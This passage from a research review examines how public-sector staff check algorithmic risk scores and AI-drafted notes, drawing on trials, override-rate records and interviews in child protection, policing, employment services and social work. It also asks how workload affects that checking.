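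The improvement was especially large among closed reports with a score of 20, the highest possible. When teams could not see the score, harm to these children was later almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see it, the figure was about 0.1 (p = 0.07 for the difference). Staff who closed reports despite seeing this score were apparently choosing safer cases. The override rate would not have shown this, because teams closed about as many high-scoring reports as before.

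Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the software, this rule did no better than the teams that were given the score. Staff therefore seem to have contributed something the software could not, most likely because they knew what the caller had said.

### What the meeting notes show

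The researchers think this happened because the score drew the team's attention to facts it did not contain. A high score based on old reports, for example, might lead someone to ask what had changed since the last report. To test this, they searched the notes a team member typed during each discussion. With the score available, 63% of notes mentioned siblings, other children or custody, compared with 59% without it (p = 0.059). Words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared in 69% of notes with the score and 65% without it (p = 0.039).

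The score probably changed what teams wrote, since it was random which teams had it for which families. It is less clear whether it changed what they thought about, because the differences are small and many of the words are ambiguous. The list of time words includes "past", "previous" and the staff's abbreviation for history, and the score mostly summarises history. The list for family structure includes "children" and "kids", but the screen showed a separate score for each child, which could have prompted the note-taker to mention them.

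The analysis also doesn't link the extra words in the notes to the better decisions. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that the notes vary a lot in quality and that they can't rule out that seeing any score, high or low, reminded staff to think about the family's history. The trial provides fairly good evidence that a tool can improve decisions without staff deferring to it, but only suggestive evidence that this tool did so by redirecting their attention.

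Discussions were about one minute shorter with the score, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so if the score saved time on reading old records, the teams mostly used that time for the rest of the discussion. The timings are rough, though. The paper gives an average of 20 minutes in one analysis, but in another, which uses only the better timestamps, about a quarter of discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. Both figures could describe the same discussions only if those longer ones averaged at least 34 minutes or so.

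### Where the score helped

Almost all of the benefit came from complicated cases. Grimon and Mills defined such cases in three ways, and the table shows the change in the index of harmful hospital visits under each definition.

| Sign of a complicated case | Share of children | Change in harm where the sign was present | Change in harm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes expressed uncertainty | 52% | −0.10 | 0.00 |
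| Discussion lasted 15 minutes or more | 27% | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Child had a relevant hospital visit in the previous six months | 16% | −0.32 | 0.00 |

The second row is the most worrying for an office that is losing staff, because limiting every discussion to ten minutes might remove most of the score's benefit. The trial can't show whether it would, because the teams chose how long to talk and presumably talked longer about harder cases. The score may have helped because those cases were hard, not because the team had time to think about them, and in that case a hurried team might benefit too.

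### Opening the score last

The tool in Douglas County was similar and came from the same developers, but staff opened it later in the review process. They were supposed to review the family's history and the new allegation, discuss them and reach an assessment before looking at the score. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 of these review meetings, held soon after the launch. The meetings covered 207 reports, only some of which went to teams with access to the score.

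When the score agreed with the team's assessment, nobody questioned it, and staff said it made sense and moved on. But the score and the assessment rest partly on the same records, so their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a family has just moved from another state. The team finds no history and leans toward closing the report, then sees a score of 1, which is low because the software found no history either. The team would feel more confident without having learned anything new.

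Staff examined scores much more closely when they disagreed with them, but nearly always to explain why the score was wrong. They said the score gave too much weight to the past or to particular risk factors, such as a parent's drinking, or could not account for the family's present situation. Some of these explanations look like proper checks. For example, one team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns about drug use were old and the agency had already investigated them. Others rested on misunderstandings. For instance, staff expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although this tool did not use them.

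A score changed the team's decision in only two cases. One report alleged physical abuse but lacked important details, and the team had decided to close it. After seeing a score of 16, someone pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. The other report alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open report. The team had planned to close the new report, but after seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling the earlier one and proposed a single investigation.

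Both changes led to more scrutiny. The transcripts contain little sign of the software replacing staff's judgment, and it could hardly have replaced their reading, since they had already done it. But the researchers did not follow what happened to the children, so the transcripts do not show whether the teams were right to reject the other scores. A team that explains away every surprising score will avoid relying too much on the software, but it may also reject good advice.

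The order of the steps may help explain why this score seemed to matter less than the one Grimon and Mills studied. The teams in their study saw the score before the main discussion, when it could still inform what they discussed. In Douglas County, acting on a surprising score meant reopening a decision that several people had just agreed on. There were also other differences between the counties. The Douglas County staff were new to the tool, had only three hours of training on it, and knew that researchers were recording them.

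The late score might also be the first step that teams skip when the office is busy. The history, the allegation and the first discussion took 10.4 of the 12.15 minutes, which left less than two for everything else. A team that was running behind could still read the file but ignore the score, without leaving any gap in its own reasoning.

The transcripts come from a larger randomised trial of the Douglas County tool. Grimon and Mills report that discussions in that trial were slightly shorter and that there was some change in how often teams investigated. But the pandemic disrupted the trial, and it was too small to show whether children were better off.

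### Supervisors in Northampton County

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a risk score at a later stage, when supervisors decide which child protection cases need closer scrutiny. Their randomised trial in Northampton County covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors with access to the score saw it alongside the standard case records.

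In this trial, children with the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care and to receive services when supervisors could see their score. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment became less common. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

These results suggest that a score can help supervisors choose which cases to examine closely when they have too many to examine them all. This score may have changed which cases supervisors looked at, whereas Grimon and Mills think theirs changed what teams looked for within a case. If supervisors did pay more attention to high-risk children, this did not noticeably reduce the services that other children received.

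However, the results are compatible with less checking. A high score might lead one supervisor to study the case closely and discover a danger that others had missed, and another to approve a placement without reading much further. Foster care placements would rise in both cases. The fall in later reports suggests that the additional placements and services did some good, but part of it may have occurred because neighbours and teachers have less reason to report parents whose child has left home.

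### Mornings with a score and afternoons without

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a risk score in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, the software could show the score to teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon, which created something close to a natural experiment. Vaithianathan also helped develop the Allegheny tool, which produces a similar score. The county's records from October 2020 to September 2023 contain 129,479 observations, each representing one child in one report.

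The effects were small. Having the score available lowered the chance of an investigation by about four percentage points for the lowest-risk reports, but after all the statistical adjustments, a difference of that size could be due to chance. Haim and Vaithianathan also report that staff sent more of the low-risk families they pursued to a gentler, less formal assessment. If so, the score may have saved investigators some work, since they can spend up to 60 days on a case.

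These findings are much less secure than one would expect from the number of records. The analysis of the score's availability uses 22,792 observations, but the main analysis of its use has only 6,845. After the launch, morning teams sent 48% of children's cases for investigation and afternoon teams 37%, a gap in the opposite direction to the estimated effect. The gap may have existed before the tool, but the researchers could not check because the older timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon meetings. The abstract describes a comparison of the two groups before and after the launch, but the researchers acknowledge in the discussion of limitations that the unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible.

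The effects also faded over time, even though staff consulted the score increasingly often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have learned from the tool and begun to anticipate its predictions, or may have come to disregard it. They also mention that the score could have become less accurate as conditions changed after the pandemic. The first explanation would be good news for an agency that had paid for the tool, but under the second, staff would have routinely spent part of a short meeting opening a score that contributed nothing to the decision.

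### What happened on busy days

These trials compared staff with and without a score, and none varied workload at random. The two Colorado studies and the morning and afternoon comparison also do not report separate results for busy and quiet days. However, a few details in them show how the offices coped when there were too many reports.

In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a team of up to four people had one hour to discuss up to four reports. On quieter days, the county could pass any that were left over to another team that afternoon or the next day. On busy days, the supervisor who led the meeting had to decide the remaining reports alone. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that group discussion makes automation bias less of a concern in this county, but on busy days some families' cases did not get one. (The practice also complicates their comparison, because some of the reports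 that afternoon teams handled on quiet days were ones that morning teams had not reached.)

The county in Grimon and Mills's trial sent some reports to an overflow group when its normal procedure could not keep up. Staff in that group did not use the score, so the researchers excluded the 544 children whose reports went there. The results therefore describe only the office's normal procedure.

Heavy workloads led one county to drop the discussion and the other to drop the score. Most theories of overreliance describe the same person spending less time on the same recommendation, so they would not account for either change in procedure. To learn how staff cuts affect checking, a researcher would first have to find out which cases still go through the usual process.

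Grimon and Mills examined team size, which is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a staff cut. Most teams had between four and six members. The score may have reduced harm more in larger teams, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell, and team size was not randomly assigned.

They also checked whether families without a score did better or worse on days when the team had scores for many others. If scores saved a lot of time, some of it might have gone to the cases without them. They found no sign of this in the length of discussions, the share of reports investigated or later harm, although they could have missed a modest effect.

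Researchers could use the data they already have to count how many reports each team faced in a morning and estimate the score's effect separately for heavy and light mornings. Chance decided which families had a score on heavy and light mornings alike, so each estimate would be fair. The difference between the two would be a less fair measure of the effect of workload, since busy mornings may also bring different kinds of report.

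### A trial that varied the workload

To isolate the effect of workload, researchers would have to randomise it along with access to the score. Some meetings would have a heavy load and others a light one, and within each, only some of the families would have a score. If H is the average harm to children in each of the four groups, the quantity of interest is

(H with score − H without score) on heavy days − (H with score − H without score) on light days

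Suppose the score reduces harm by 0.05 standard deviations on light days and has no effect on heavy days. The first bracket is then 0, the second is −0.05, and the result is 0.05. A positive result means the score helps less when staff are busy, and a negative result means it helps more, which could happen if the score saved hurried staff from reading old records.

Such a trial would have to be large. With four equal groups, the margin of error on this result is twice as wide as the margin on the score's overall effect among the same children. To match the precision of Grimon and Mills's main result, researchers would need about 18,700 children, four times as many as in that trial. At that trial's pace, one county would take more than five years to reach this number. Researchers would probably need even more children, because all the reports in a meeting would share the same workload and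 so would not be fully independent tests of its effect.

Several counties could run the trial together, or researchers could measure checking directly instead of waiting for hospital records. For example, they could log which records the team opened and for how long. An independent reviewer could also read a sample of files with no time limit and note any fact that should have made the team doubt the score, such as a record belonging to someone else. Researchers could then compare how often teams noticed these facts on heavy and light days. None of the trials so far has measured this, so they cannot show how often staff followed a score when the file showed it was wrong.

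An agency could study the effects of workload by bringing in an extra team on randomly chosen days and comparing those days with ordinary ones. This would avoid deliberately overloading staff, which no agency should do when children may be in danger.

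## Records of how often officials depart from algorithmic recommendations

Few agencies will ever run a randomised trial, but many can count how often staff override the software's recommendations. A low override rate does not by itself show that nobody is checking, though critics often cite it as evidence of this.

Two offices can both override 3% of recommendations even if only one of them checks any. Suppose each receives 10,000 recommendations a year from a tool that is right 97% of the time. In one office, staff spend nine minutes checking each recommendation and reject the 300 that are wrong. In the other, staff check nothing and reject 300 at random, perhaps because a record with no overrides would look bad. Only about nine of those 300 are wrong, so the second office rejects about 291 correct recommendations and accepts about 291 wrong ones.

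| | Staff check everything | Staff check nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Time per case | Nine minutes | A few seconds |
| Overrides that were right | 300 of 300 | 9 of 300 |
| Errors among accepted recommendations | 0 of 9,700 | 291 of 9,700 |
| Wrong decisions | 0 | 582 |

Any of the measures in the middle three rows would distinguish the careful office from the careless one. The quickest test is to reopen ten overrides from each office. All ten from the careful office would be sound, and there is about a three-in-four chance that all ten from the careless office would be mistakes. Auditing accepted recommendations takes longer, because an auditor would need to check about 100 from the careless office to have a 95% chance of finding even one error. Time logs are easy to collect but less reliable, because a file can be open on the screen while the official does something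 else.

A staff cut would also affect the two offices' override rates differently. If the careful office could check only half its cases, its rate would fall to 1.5%. The careless office could lose most of its staff and still override 3%, so a steady rate after a cut is weak evidence that officials are checking cases carefully.

### Where officials rarely depart

In 2014, Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, using a score based on 24 pieces of information. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and the clerk could accept or refuse the profile. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results. The article gives lack of time as the main reason they so rarely did so, along with fear of trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. It does not explain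 how these reasons were established or compare busy job centres with quiet ones.

The clerks' acceptance did not reflect confidence in the tool. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. After a Constitutional Court ruling, the government decided to scrap the tool by the end of 2019.

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that she will suffer it again. An officer fills in a form, and the software assigns a risk level that guides how much protection the woman gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers leave the level unchanged 95% of the time.

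Eticas took that figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also dates it to 2014. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, still uses it to describe how officers behave, but the system has changed a good deal since 2014. A scale added in 2019 automatically raises some risk levels when it detects a high risk of homicide, which may have replaced some of the increases that officers used to make. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the Interior Ministry's security department, introduced a new protocol in January 2025. The override rate could now be quite different.

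The override rate may also cover only one kind of disagreement. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, explains that officers can raise the risk level if they think a woman needs more protection. If they could not lower it, the override rate would not show how often they thought it was too high. Raising the level also creates work for the police. In July 2022, 2,839 officers were protecting more than 73,000 women, or about 26 each. An officer who had read the case carefully might still hesitate to raise the level, much as Allegheny County's screeners seem to hold back reports when investigators are busy.

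The evidence that workload keeps the departure rate low is weak. Eticas cites Estévez Mendoza (2020) for the suggestion that officers question the score less when they have more work. Estévez Mendoza describes that work, *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, as a reflective analysis that starts from a court ruling, so it is probably a better source of arguments than of measurements. Sanz Gallardo also names workload pressure as a cause but gives no data.

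In 2020, Spain's National High Court found the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect a woman who had reported her husband. The software had rated her risk as "low". Officers overrode this rating and changed it to "not appreciated", the lowest level, without making further inquiries (Del Pozo Pérez, 2023). In an agency's statistics, this change would count as independent human judgment.

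Officers who raised risk levels at random would probably miss the cases that the software had rated too low. In a sample of 407 cases that Martínez Garay discusses, the software rated 211 women as having no appreciable risk, and three of them reported new violence within three months. Raising 5% of those 211 ratings at random would have had about a one-in-seven chance of including any of the three. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officers do better than chance. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm.

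Sanz Gallardo cites an analysis in which 55 of 247 women killed after a police assessment had a risk level of "low" or "negligible". In some of these cases, the file may not have contained evidence that the level was too low.

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, whether an inmate will commit another violent offence. Martínez Garay's team found that it identifies low-risk inmates fairly well but wrongly rates many others as high-risk. Even so, prosecutors tend to give a lot of weight to medium and high ratings when courts review how strictly a prison should hold someone. If prison staff rarely change a rating, many false alarms will reach court with the apparent backing of both the software and a professional.

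### Judgment that comes before the recommendation

Officials often influence a recommendation before the algorithm produces it, because they choose the answers it uses. Polish clerks questioned each unemployed person and chose the closest match to each answer from a list. The list for the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. Spanish police officers have to decide whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated or whether sex was forced. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every item on the form calls for this kind of judgment.

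A clerk who disagreed with a profile could therefore have tried a different answer instead of overriding the result and having to defend the override to a supervisor. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happened, but AlgorithmWatch reports that job centres sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. Clerks in Poland may have disagreed with the profile in well over 1% of cases.

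Hurried officials can also make errors at this stage. If an officer with ten minutes for an interview misses a threat and ticks "no", the software will produce a level that matches the form, so comparing the two would not reveal the mistake. Only another conversation with the woman could reveal it, and she may be too frightened or distressed to give a full account the first time.

### Where officials depart often

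Swedish caseworkers depart from recommendations far more often. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examines 130,705 decisions made in 2022 by 892 caseworkers at the public employment service. The agency's software predicts whether a job seeker will find work within six months and recommends either searching independently or joining a programme. The programme can be coaching from a private provider or something more intensive, such as training. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score behind it, meets the job seeker remotely and then decides.

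The average caseworker departed from 13.5% of the software's recommendations. The rate was 9.3% when the software recommended searching independently and 53.7% when it recommended a programme.

The higher rate probably exaggerates how often caseworkers disagreed with the software. The records do not contain the caseworkers' decisions, so Rambjer inferred them. When the software recommended intensive support, Rambjer usually counted a departure if the person did not start any programme within three months. That would include someone who found a job in the sixth week or whose course began in the fourth month, even if the caseworker had agreed with the software.

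Departures from a recommendation of coaching are more certain, because caseworkers had to record a reason. But these made up only 3,161 of the roughly 6,500 departures from programme recommendations, so at least half of the total was counted using the three-month rule.

Many of the recorded reasons had little to do with the software's prediction. The most common was that the person already had some work or was about to start a job, which normally rules out a programme anyway. In these cases, the caseworker applied a rule to a fact that the software had not taken into account. This checking is useful, and it requires a meeting long enough for the caseworker to learn the fact.

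### Whether the overrides help

A researcher judging an override has to know what would have happened without it. If a caseworker sends someone to a programme, nobody can observe whether that person would have found work without it. Rambjer deals with this problem using a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed for American bail hearings. Rambjer's use of the method relies on job seekers booking a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will get, so all caseworkers see similar people on average.

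Suppose that caseworkers who leave 80% of job seekers to search alone see 58% of those people find work, and that caseworkers who leave 90% see 57%. If the trend continues, a caseworker who left everyone to search alone would see 56% find work. Repeating the calculation for people above a given score estimates how the software's choices would have turned out, including for people whom caseworkers sent to programmes.

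On this measure, only 20% of caseworkers did better than the recommendations, although 71% did better than choosing at random. When caseworkers and the software left the same share of people to search alone, the people the caseworkers chose were 1.3 percentage points less likely to find full-time work within six months than those the software chose. The software itself classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for guessing, and the agency updated it in 2023 because it performed poorly.

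Departures also seem to have reduced employment overall. Having a caseworker who departed from the software's recommendations at the average rate, rather than never, lowered a job seeker's chance of full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months the effect on employment was no longer statistically significant, but earnings were still about 3% lower.

The recorded reasons help separate good overrides from bad ones. The table covers people for whom the software recommended coaching but the caseworker chose independent search. It compares their employment rate with the 55.6% expected if caseworkers had picked people at random.

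| Caseworker's reason | Job seekers | Difference in employment, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Has some work or will soon start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Has a good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already gets help from an organisation funded by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 |
| Sits on a company's board and is not eligible | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

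Caseworkers who relied on their own estimate of someone's chances did moderately well. They did badly when they gave way to a job seeker who didn't want the programme, although the low figure does not prove that the programme would have helped. Caseworkers who are behind schedule may be more tempted to give way, since a job seeker who keeps refusing has to go to another unit for a possible sanction. Rambjer did not measure caseworkers' workload, so the data do not show whether this happened.

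There is a reasonable objection to scoring caseworkers in this way. The software looks for people who are unlikely to find work alone, and they may not be the people whom a programme would help most. Rambjer writes the value of giving someone a place as

α × (chance of not finding work alone) + (1 − α) × (gain from the programme)

where α is the weight that policymakers put on need. Take one job seeker with a 30% chance of finding work alone, which a programme would raise by two points, and another with a 60% chance, which it would raise by 15. If α is 0.5, the first is worth 0.36 and the second about 0.28, so the place should go to the first. If α is 0.1, the values are about 0.09 and 0.18, and it should go to the second. A caseworker who overrode the software to help the second person would look like a poor predictor while making a defensible choice. But if Swedish caseworkers were trying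 to raise employment in this way, the lower employment in the first six months suggests that they mostly failed.

Caseworkers distributed programme places more evenly than the software recommended. The software recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden, a larger gap than the difference in their job prospects justified. Caseworkers assigned programmes to 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of people born in Sweden. The fall in employment was concentrated among people born in Sweden, so some of the gain in fairness may have reduced employment.

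Bail decisions avoid part of the problem, because detaining the defendants most likely to offend before trial also prevents the most offences. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Glaeser and colleagues found that city inspectors also overrode recommendations without improving results, partly because they were pursuing other departmental aims.

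If these results apply elsewhere, officials who are too busy to override recommendations might do less harm, depending on which overrides they give up. For example, a Swedish caseworker with half the time might stop asking whether someone has a job starting next month, but still give in when someone refuses a programme.

### Reacting without overriding

Officials can also respond to software in ways that override rates would not capture. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes an experiment at the employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. A total of 86 caseworkers estimated how long each of 3,183 job seekers would be unemployed. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, they then saw an algorithm's estimate, which came with no recommendation that they could override.

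Seeing the algorithm's estimate made little difference to what caseworkers believed when surveyed again about three months later, though they answered this second survey in only 37% of cases. They would have been right to give the estimate little weight, because the algorithm explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%.

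The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment, but the algorithm's estimates made them more likely to hold a second meeting within a month with people predicted to find work quickly. These people did leave unemployment sooner. Without the estimates, caseworkers did not favour people they themselves expected to find work quickly, so a simple preference for easy cases does not explain the change.

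Arni and Körtner think that caseworkers were avoiding blame. Supervisors monitored how long people stayed unemployed, and if someone with a favourable prediction was still looking for work after six months, the caseworker would seem to be at fault. This explanation rests on a model that fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly. If it is right, software can change how officials spend their time even when they have little faith in it. In an office with no hours to spare, extra meetings for the people who need them least would presumably leave less time for other job seekers.

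Caseworkers could also avoid the experiment by not filling in the extra questionnaire. Those short of time had an obvious reason to skip it, and the results do not cover the cases they left out.

### Rules, defaults and time

Workload alone may not explain the difference between the Polish and Swedish figures, because the rules also differed. AlgorithmWatch's account gives some support to the idea that Polish clerks were too busy to think about the recommendations, but the clerks also worried about what their supervisors would say. Swedish caseworkers could often depart from a recommendation without asking anyone, though they needed a committee's approval to give coaching to someone for whom the software had not recommended it. In Allegheny County, supervisors often overrode the high-risk default even though they had to document their reasons. The Home Office's immigration tool reportedly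 requires caseworkers to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, so the extra paperwork could keep its override rate low whatever their workload.

In the Swedish records, the same caseworkers in the same year departed from 9.3% of one kind of recommendation and 53.7% of another, so override rates can vary widely even when staffing does not change. The way Rambjer inferred decisions may account for part of this 44-percentage-point gap. The gap between Poland's rate and Sweden's average is less than 13 points, and differences in rules, software and record-keeping could easily produce all of it.

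Comparing the same caseworkers on busy and quiet days would be a better test of workload's effect. The Swedish agency already records when each meeting happens, and job seekers cannot choose their caseworker. However, busy periods may bring in different kinds of job seekers.

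## What public employees say and what observers have seen

An agency's records rarely show why an official followed or rejected a recommendation, so some researchers have asked officials directly. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 people in children's services at four sites, one in the United States and three in Britain. The American site used a risk score. The British sites used either flags based on fixed rules or a two-page AI briefing on each case. Snow grouped the interviewees by how they described using the tool, and two people fit into two groups each.

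| Use of the tool | People | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Combined it with their own judgement | 9 | Willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool |
| Ignored it | 5 | Said it had no effect on their decisions |
| Deferred to it | 1 | Relied entirely on it in at least one example |

The 13 interviewees rarely described deferring to their AI tools. But five were not yet using their tool and could only describe what they expected to do. The tools' designers had set up the interviews, and 12 of the 13 were optimistic about technology, so they may not be typical.

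As in Allegheny County, staff who reject a tool's output may still be checking it. One of Snow's examples of ignoring the tool is a person who would phone the school if a colleague was worried about a child's attendance, even if the tool showed attendance of 100%.

Snow found five conditions that seemed to influence whether people combined the tool with their own judgement or ignored it. Those who combined the two tended to understand how the tool worked, accept that human judgement has limits and think the tool was useful. Many had also had a chance to suggest improvements, and found that the tool mostly confirmed what they expected. The opposite was generally true of people who ignored the tool.

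Time was not one of the five, but Snow assumed from the start that officials in this field work under time pressure and did not compare busy people with less busy ones, so the interviews are not evidence that time is unimportant. One official's routine suggests that it does matter. Her tool's flags were often out of date. Another user of the same tool went to a school to discuss a child it had flagged as high risk and learned there that the child had died. The first official gave partner organisations two weeks' notice of the children she wanted to discuss, which let them gather current information. An official who has to decide on the day a case arrives could not do this.

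### Two minutes or line by line

Social workers in Britain have quickly adopted AI transcription tools, which record a conversation and draft the official note of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, studied their use in 17 English and Scottish councils in 2025. It held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers.

The time social workers spent checking the drafts varied enormously. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, said in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that some spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the note into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and took so long that the tool saved them no time. According to a summary of the study by CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, some of those who skimmed were under extreme time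 pressure. This is the most direct link between workload and checking in any of these interviews, though interviews can't show whether the same people would check more carefully in a quieter week.

Two minutes is enough to read a short summary but not a transcript. An hour-long meeting at 150 spoken words a minute produces about 9,000 words, and someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 500 in two minutes. Social workers have one advantage over a hotline screener looking at a risk score, because they were in the room and can compare the note with what they remember. But memories fade, so a backlog could make these checks worse by delaying them.

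The most serious error social workers described was a note that wrongly reported signs of suicidal thoughts in someone who had never mentioned any, though the social worker caught it. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, reports that others had found wrong names, "gibberish" and a passage about a cat in a child's file. One told the researchers that the tool's language about children was "horrific" and took a lot of time to correct.

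Anyone who was at the meeting and reads the note should notice most of these. Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, points out in *Scribe and prejudice?* that a slight but persistent gender bias in the summaries would be harder to spot, because each note might look reasonable and the pattern might be visible only to someone comparing many of them.

Nobody in the study reported errors getting into their own records, but several people had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. They could all have been reporting honestly. Suppose every social worker misses an error in one note out of 50. They would not know about these errors, because they would have corrected any they noticed, but someone who reads 100 of their colleagues' notes would come across about two. Asking staff about errors in work they have taken over from someone else is therefore likely to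 give a better estimate than asking about their own work, although several people may report the same memorable error.

### What managers want done with the time

Some social workers told the institute that the tools had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. For several, the main benefit was finishing work on time. Parker reports that most felt free to decide how to use the time they saved, but one team leader suggested that larger caseloads or quicker appointments might follow.

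Some managers already had plans for the time the tool saved. One wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one, according to Professional Social Work Magazine. Managers also spoke of pressure to show a return on the money spent. A social worker said their team was asked about time saved more often than about the quality of the notes. A second daily visit would use up the saved time and add a second note to check, so a social worker who had been reading every line might no longer be able to.

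Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that some other areas had used the time saved to give staff more cases. He refused to do this because the council's social workers were already too busy. Before the council adopted its tool, staff in children and families services averaged nine hours of unpaid overtime a week. In a pilot with a team that protects vulnerable adults, the tool saved staff up to nine hours a week. If children's staff saved as much, they would only return to their contracted hours, with no time left for extra cases or more careful checking.

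Morgan's council requires staff to edit every note and expects managers to look for notes that read as though AI wrote them. This is a sensible precaution, but a manager who was not at the meeting can spot stiff or generic language much more easily than a false statement in natural prose.

The probation service in England and Wales uses a similar tool, Justice Transcribe. *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) reports that the tool summarised more than 150,000 meetings between October 2025 and February 2026 and saved over 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes per meeting. Bowie does not say whether this figure accounts for the time officers spent checking the summaries. If it doesn't, ten minutes of checking per summary would cancel out the average saving.

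Governments have also emphasised time savings in trials of general writing assistants. Microsoft reports that Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, said AI tools were "saving civil servants time every day" when he announced the results of a trial of Microsoft's Copilot in June 2025. But time saved on a task does not always make an organisation more productive, a point the Ada Lovelace Institute illustrates with Copilot pilots, according to CASCAIDr's summary. One reason may be that some of the work moves to someone else. If an official saves 20 minutes by sending out an unchecked draft, a colleague may have to spend half an hour correcting it.

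### When AI adds work

The same thing can happen to whole offices. Shorey retells how Indiana tried to automate applications for food and medical benefits, in a study of American state and local government that draws on news reports, public documents and private meetings. Online forms and a call centre replaced interviews with experienced caseworkers. The call centre's new staff lacked the experience to assess complicated cases and could not keep up with indexing millions of pages of documents. Denials rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left.

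The Indiana case shows how automation can increase the workload of experienced employees, who are the people an agency would want to check its software. It offers little evidence about overreliance, because the staff were not checking AI recommendations.

When journalists asked New York City's public chatbot whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, it said yes, although federal law forbids this. Older government chatbots give answers that staff have written in advance. Georgia's chatbot used 30 pairs of questions and answers, and an official could check all of them in a day or two. When a chatbot composes a new answer each time, staff have no fixed list to check and may learn of a mistake only after someone has acted on it.

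Shorey also cites a survey in which more than 75% of workers said that AI had added to their workload in at least one way, though it may still have saved them time overall. Think Digital Partners' *Public sector faces mounting AI pressures amid do more with less reality* (2026) reports a survey of public sector IT staff in which 74% said that AI was changing how their teams worked without reducing the overall workload. In the same survey, 32% said their mental load had increased, and 35% said it had fallen in some areas and risen in others. IT staff mostly don't decide cases, so these figures may not apply to a benefits office or a hotline.

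### A survey of British civil servants

The largest recent British survey to ask staff about AI in any detail comes from the FDA, a trade union for managers and professionals in public service, and the Fabian Society, a left-leaning think tank. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) surveyed 2,067 FDA members in August and September 2025. Only 29% said their employer had consulted them about AI at work, and 49% were at least moderately concerned about how their department was using it.

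Of the 1,478 respondents whose grade the survey recorded, 77% were at grade 7 or above, which covers senior managers and policy specialists. Many of them probably handle few individual cases themselves and instead supervise or advise the officials who do.

Of the 1,087 respondents who explained their concerns in their own words, only 3% (about 33 people) described something that had actually gone wrong. Of these, 78% described mistakes that nobody had caught by checking. One had received AI-written text that its author clearly hadn't read in full, and had to raise this with them. The unchecked work was someone else's, as in the social work study.

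Otto and Donaghy conclude that staff are worried mainly because departments have communicated badly, not because they have experienced harm. The 3% is weak support for this. It comes from people explaining why they were concerned, and someone who had seen an error might well have written about job losses instead. It also leaves out every error that nobody noticed. (A press release, FDA's *Back civil servants to ‘rewire Whitehall’, report urges*, gives the figure as 3% of respondents, but 33 people are only 1.6% of everyone surveyed.)

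Gaps in safeguards were a much more common theme, raised by 41% of the 1,087. More than half of that group, or roughly 260 people, mentioned how departments were introducing or overseeing AI. One wrote that if nobody reviews the output, AI is in effect making the decisions. The survey's main questions covered experience of AI, consultation, training and obstacles to using it. They did not cover how long people spend checking AI output or whether they have enough time to check it. Among those who had not used AI to improve their team's work, 30% said they had no time to use it that way.

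Other recent surveys have also focused on different questions. The British government's survey of civil servants asked about AI for the first time in 2025. The two questions, described in *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026), were whether AI saved people at least an hour a week and how much they expected it to change their jobs. About 26% reported saving that much time, and Bowie notes that the savings were lowest in departments with many frontline staff. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, asked more than 1,000 civil servants in 12 American states about their use of AI, its risks, and the policies and training that should accompany it.

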